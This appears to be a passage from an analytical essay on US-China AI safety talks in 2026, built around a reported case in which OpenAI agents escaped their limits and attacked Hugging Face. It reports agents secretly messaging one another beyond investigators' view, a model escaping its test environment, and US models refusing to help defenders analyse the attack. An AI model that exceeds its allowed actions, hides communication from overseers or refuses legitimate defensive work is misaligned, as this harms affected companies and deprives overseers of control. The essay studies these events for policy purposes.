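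The state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* covered the break-in within three days of OpenAI's disclosure. In *OpenAI's Model Loses Control, a Chinese Open-Source Model "Saves the Day"* (Cui, 2026), Huang Wenhong of CCID, a Chinese research institute, said that "loss of control" meant that a model's abilities had outgrown the limits people had set for it. Huang thought that the model had no will to disobey, but that its task gave it a motive to overstep its limits and its abilities gave it the means. Many American safety researchers would accept this description almost word for word.

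Other Chinese experts were less alarmed. Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, said the OpenAI case showed that people were overestimating the risk of loss of control and that AI was still essentially a tool. But he also thought that AI agents, which can act as well as answer questions, were making safety harder. China Newsweek, which interviewed him for *The Giants Are Panicking* (2026), also mentions internet users who felt that *Westworld*, an American television series about machines that become conscious, was starting to come true. At least some Chinese and American readers were evidently drawing on the same fictional image.

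Much of the coverage focused instead on the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack. Leading American models had refused to help because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the nationalist *Global Times*, quotes an expert who said that this exposed "structural flaws" in America's closed approach to AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the Chinese model had helped to resolve the crisis. EconoTimes notes that, by Hugging Face's own timeline, its security team had already contained the intrusion and the model helped only with the later investigation.

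Even the *Global Times* article ended with an appeal for cooperation. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that China and the United States could work together to monitor risks and respond to attacks. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, published in the *South China Morning Post*, Wei (2026) argued that closed models are not inherently safer and that countries must cooperate. So Chinese readers learned that an AI system had got out of control, but many learned it from a story in which America caused the problem and China helped to solve it.

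### Alarm in September

The September warnings might have been persuasive in Beijing because they came from people inside the companies that build the most advanced models, and a company rarely gains by calling its own product dangerous. But Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Amodei's essay also said a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". A Chinese reader who accepted that AI was becoming dangerous would also have read that China was part of the danger.

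The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded mainly to the second half. On 14 September a reporter asked its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about calls for a slowdown from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. In Xinhua's version of the exchange, published that afternoon, Guo answered that spreading "threat narratives" and pursuing confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance and served nobody's interests.

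The next day Guo sounded more like the people he had criticised. Xinhua reported that when he was asked whether someone might use AI to make biological weapons, he said that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly people had to improve their measures against loss of control. He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, which regulators had published the day before. He also said a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone. He seems to have objected to Americans defining the danger and deciding who should slow down, rather than to the idea that there was a danger.

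On 14 September, the American president called the most extreme fear a hoax and the Chinese government complained about threat narratives. Six days later, Bessent and He met in New York and agreed to continue talking about AI safety. Officials had already been in contact for several weeks. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had met the Chinese science minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. The talks continued despite both governments' public scepticism, which is good evidence that official talks can go ahead while leaders reject the most frightening version of the disaster. The two governments may still have shared a more modest fear, such as the one Mythos had inspired.

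### Vulnerability without trust

Under the American proposal of 20 September, each government would notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how this would work. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it could become the two countries' first mechanism designed specifically for an AI crisis. He thought it required them only to acknowledge "the existence of shared vulnerabilities", not to establish strategic trust first.

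Sun's condition requires less than a shared image. Each side has to see that both could be victims, but the two sides need not picture the same event or agree on how likely it is. Two neighbours can agree to call each other if there is a fire, even if one worries about lightning and the other about cigarettes.

Their different pictures might matter again when they decide which incidents to report. Sun wants the two sides to agree on how to classify incidents, and the Hugging Face case shows why that would be difficult. It involved a private company, killed no one and fell below the reporting thresholds in American state law. An official who pictures runaway AI would want to hear about it at once, but one who pictures terrorists with a stolen model might not think it worth reporting.

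Chinese scholars had suggested something similar before the accident. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article published soon after the May summit, collects their proposals. On 12 May Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, called for ways to communicate about AI incidents and warned that one side might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Two days later Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. These proposals show that experts could see the need for a crisis line before the break-in, though not that Washington got the idea from them, since crisis lines are an old device.

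Experience suggests that a hotline may go unused. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, the Chinese military did not connect the American defence secretary's call. Governments seem least willing to answer when they are angry, which is when a misunderstanding is most dangerous.

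The Hugging Face case also shows that a government cannot report an incident it does not know about. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, but the investigators did not know that the agents had been leaving one another messages. The agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July and attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI told the public eight days later. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal was missing the involvement of private companies.

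### Do warning shots change minds?

The events of that summer support the view that AI accidents supply a shared image. After the break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its testing and added safeguards. Lim and Kok report that calls for independent safety tests and common global standards grew more urgent. By mid-September the heads of several rival AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and the United States was proposing the kind of notification system one would expect a government to want after such an accident. The November warning in *Qiushi* about models escaping human constraints probably refers to incidents like this one.

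None of this shows that the accident was decisive. The official talks were already due to begin, and Anthropic's staff had seen other evidence inside their own company. The accident may also have mostly encouraged people who were already worried. Chatham House observes that it cast a long shadow over a debate "conducted almost entirely in the language of competition", but much of the reaction used that language too. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) relays a Reuters report that some feared guardrails on American models would drive customers to Chinese rivals. A reader could therefore conclude that American models needed fewer restrictions, even though the accident involved a runaway American model.

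A calculation shows how much depends on what people think the accident means. In the earlier example of two states in a race, one put the chance that the race would end in disaster at 10 percent and the other put it at 2.5 percent. Suppose that both consider an accident like this three times as likely if the race is heading for disaster as if it is not. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, each multiplies its odds by three:

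10/90 × 3 = 1/3, or a probability of 25 percent

2.5/97.5 × 3 = 1/13, or a probability of about 7 percent

The accident has widened the gap between the two states' estimates of the risk from 7.5 percentage points to about 18. But with the harm still at 20, their expected losses are now 5 and about 1.4. Both are above 1, so mutual restraint has become stable, although the former sceptic must be at least 70 percent sure that its rival will hold back. An accident can therefore make an agreement possible even if the two sides still disagree about the danger.

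This only works if the sceptic sees the accident as evidence about AI in general. If he blames one careless company, he may think the accident was equally likely whether or not the race is heading for disaster. His estimate then stays at 2.5 percent, and he keeps racing. Thomas, who blames OpenAI's managers, and the expert in the *Global Times*, who blames America's closed approach, both come close to this reading.

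An accident can also increase demand for the technology that caused it. The agents that embarrassed OpenAI showed they could attack a real company over several days without human help, and some officials will want that ability for themselves. Defenders may also want more capable AI. Huang, who described loss of control so clearly, also recommended fighting AI with AI, because human analysts cannot keep up with attacks at machine speed. If both countries follow this advice, each will build stronger cyber systems for defence, and neither will be able to tell whether the other's systems are only defensive.

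An accident is unlikely to change some people's views of the other side. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure on chip exports. Someone who agrees could accept everything OpenAI said about the break-in and still want to stay as far ahead of China as possible.

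### A weaker Castle Bravo

The closest nuclear parallel is Castle Bravo, the 1954 hydrogen-bomb test whose fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat. Both accidents happened during American tests that went beyond what their designers had planned, and both harmed people who had no part in the tests.

The victims were very different. One of the fishermen died, and anyone who read about the crew could imagine being in their place. The victim in 2026 was a company that lost some data, which few people can identify with. Chinese developers did have something at stake, because their models had accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face's downloads over the past year. Chen and colleagues cite this figure to show that Chinese models are popular, not to argue that China should worry about the attack.

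Castle Bravo was also easier for outsiders to examine. The boat carried the dust back to Japan, where scientists who did not work for the American government could measure it. Hugging Face found traces of the attack on its own machines, but it learned whose agents had left them only when OpenAI admitted it. The day before, OpenAI had revealed that it had shut down another model that had escaped its test environment. The public would probably never have heard of that case if OpenAI had not disclosed it.

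In 1954 everyone knew who had exploded the bomb, although the American authorities played down the health hazard. There is now comparable agreement about what OpenAI's agents did, since OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have all published accounts of it, but people disagree about why it matters. With fallout, it was much easier to reason from the accident to the catastrophe. A war would spread the same kind of dust that had fallen on the fishermen, only far more of it, so the scientists could estimate the effect largely by multiplication. Reasoning from stolen test answers to the end of humanity requires an argument about what goals more capable agents would have and what they could do, and experts disagree about that argument.

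It may also be too early to judge. Pugwash first met more than three years after Castle Bravo, and by early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the break-in.

### Officials and scientists

Nearly all the diplomacy of 2026 involved officials. Scientists and other experts had begun their own talks years earlier, and Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West. In *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue*, a published conversation, R. David Edelman, who has taken part in one of these dialogues for seven years, says that "mutual anxiety" about AI seems to unite the United States and China more than any other issue. The Hugging Face break-in therefore cannot have started these dialogues, although it may give their members something better to discuss.

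The official talks are evidence about the policy version of the claim. They are weak evidence of what scientists need, because a government may open talks to protect a trade truce or to look responsible. But they do make it easier for scientists to meet. When both presidents have said the subject is worth discussing, a Chinese researcher can more easily get permission to meet Americans, and an American can more easily defend going.

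A small poll by Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, suggests that officials and unofficial participants disagree about the prospects for the new official talks with China. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups considered cooperation valuable, but the former officials saw a better than even chance of productive talks on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The unofficial participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

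Kimmel drew the respondents largely from personal contacts, so their thirteen answers are weak evidence. The former officials may have learned from experience that talks with China disappoint, or they may have spent less time on AI. The topics that rated best on feasibility and value combined were chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI models, biosecurity controls, non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Kimmel published these results two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, yet AI that escapes from its makers was not among the leading topics.
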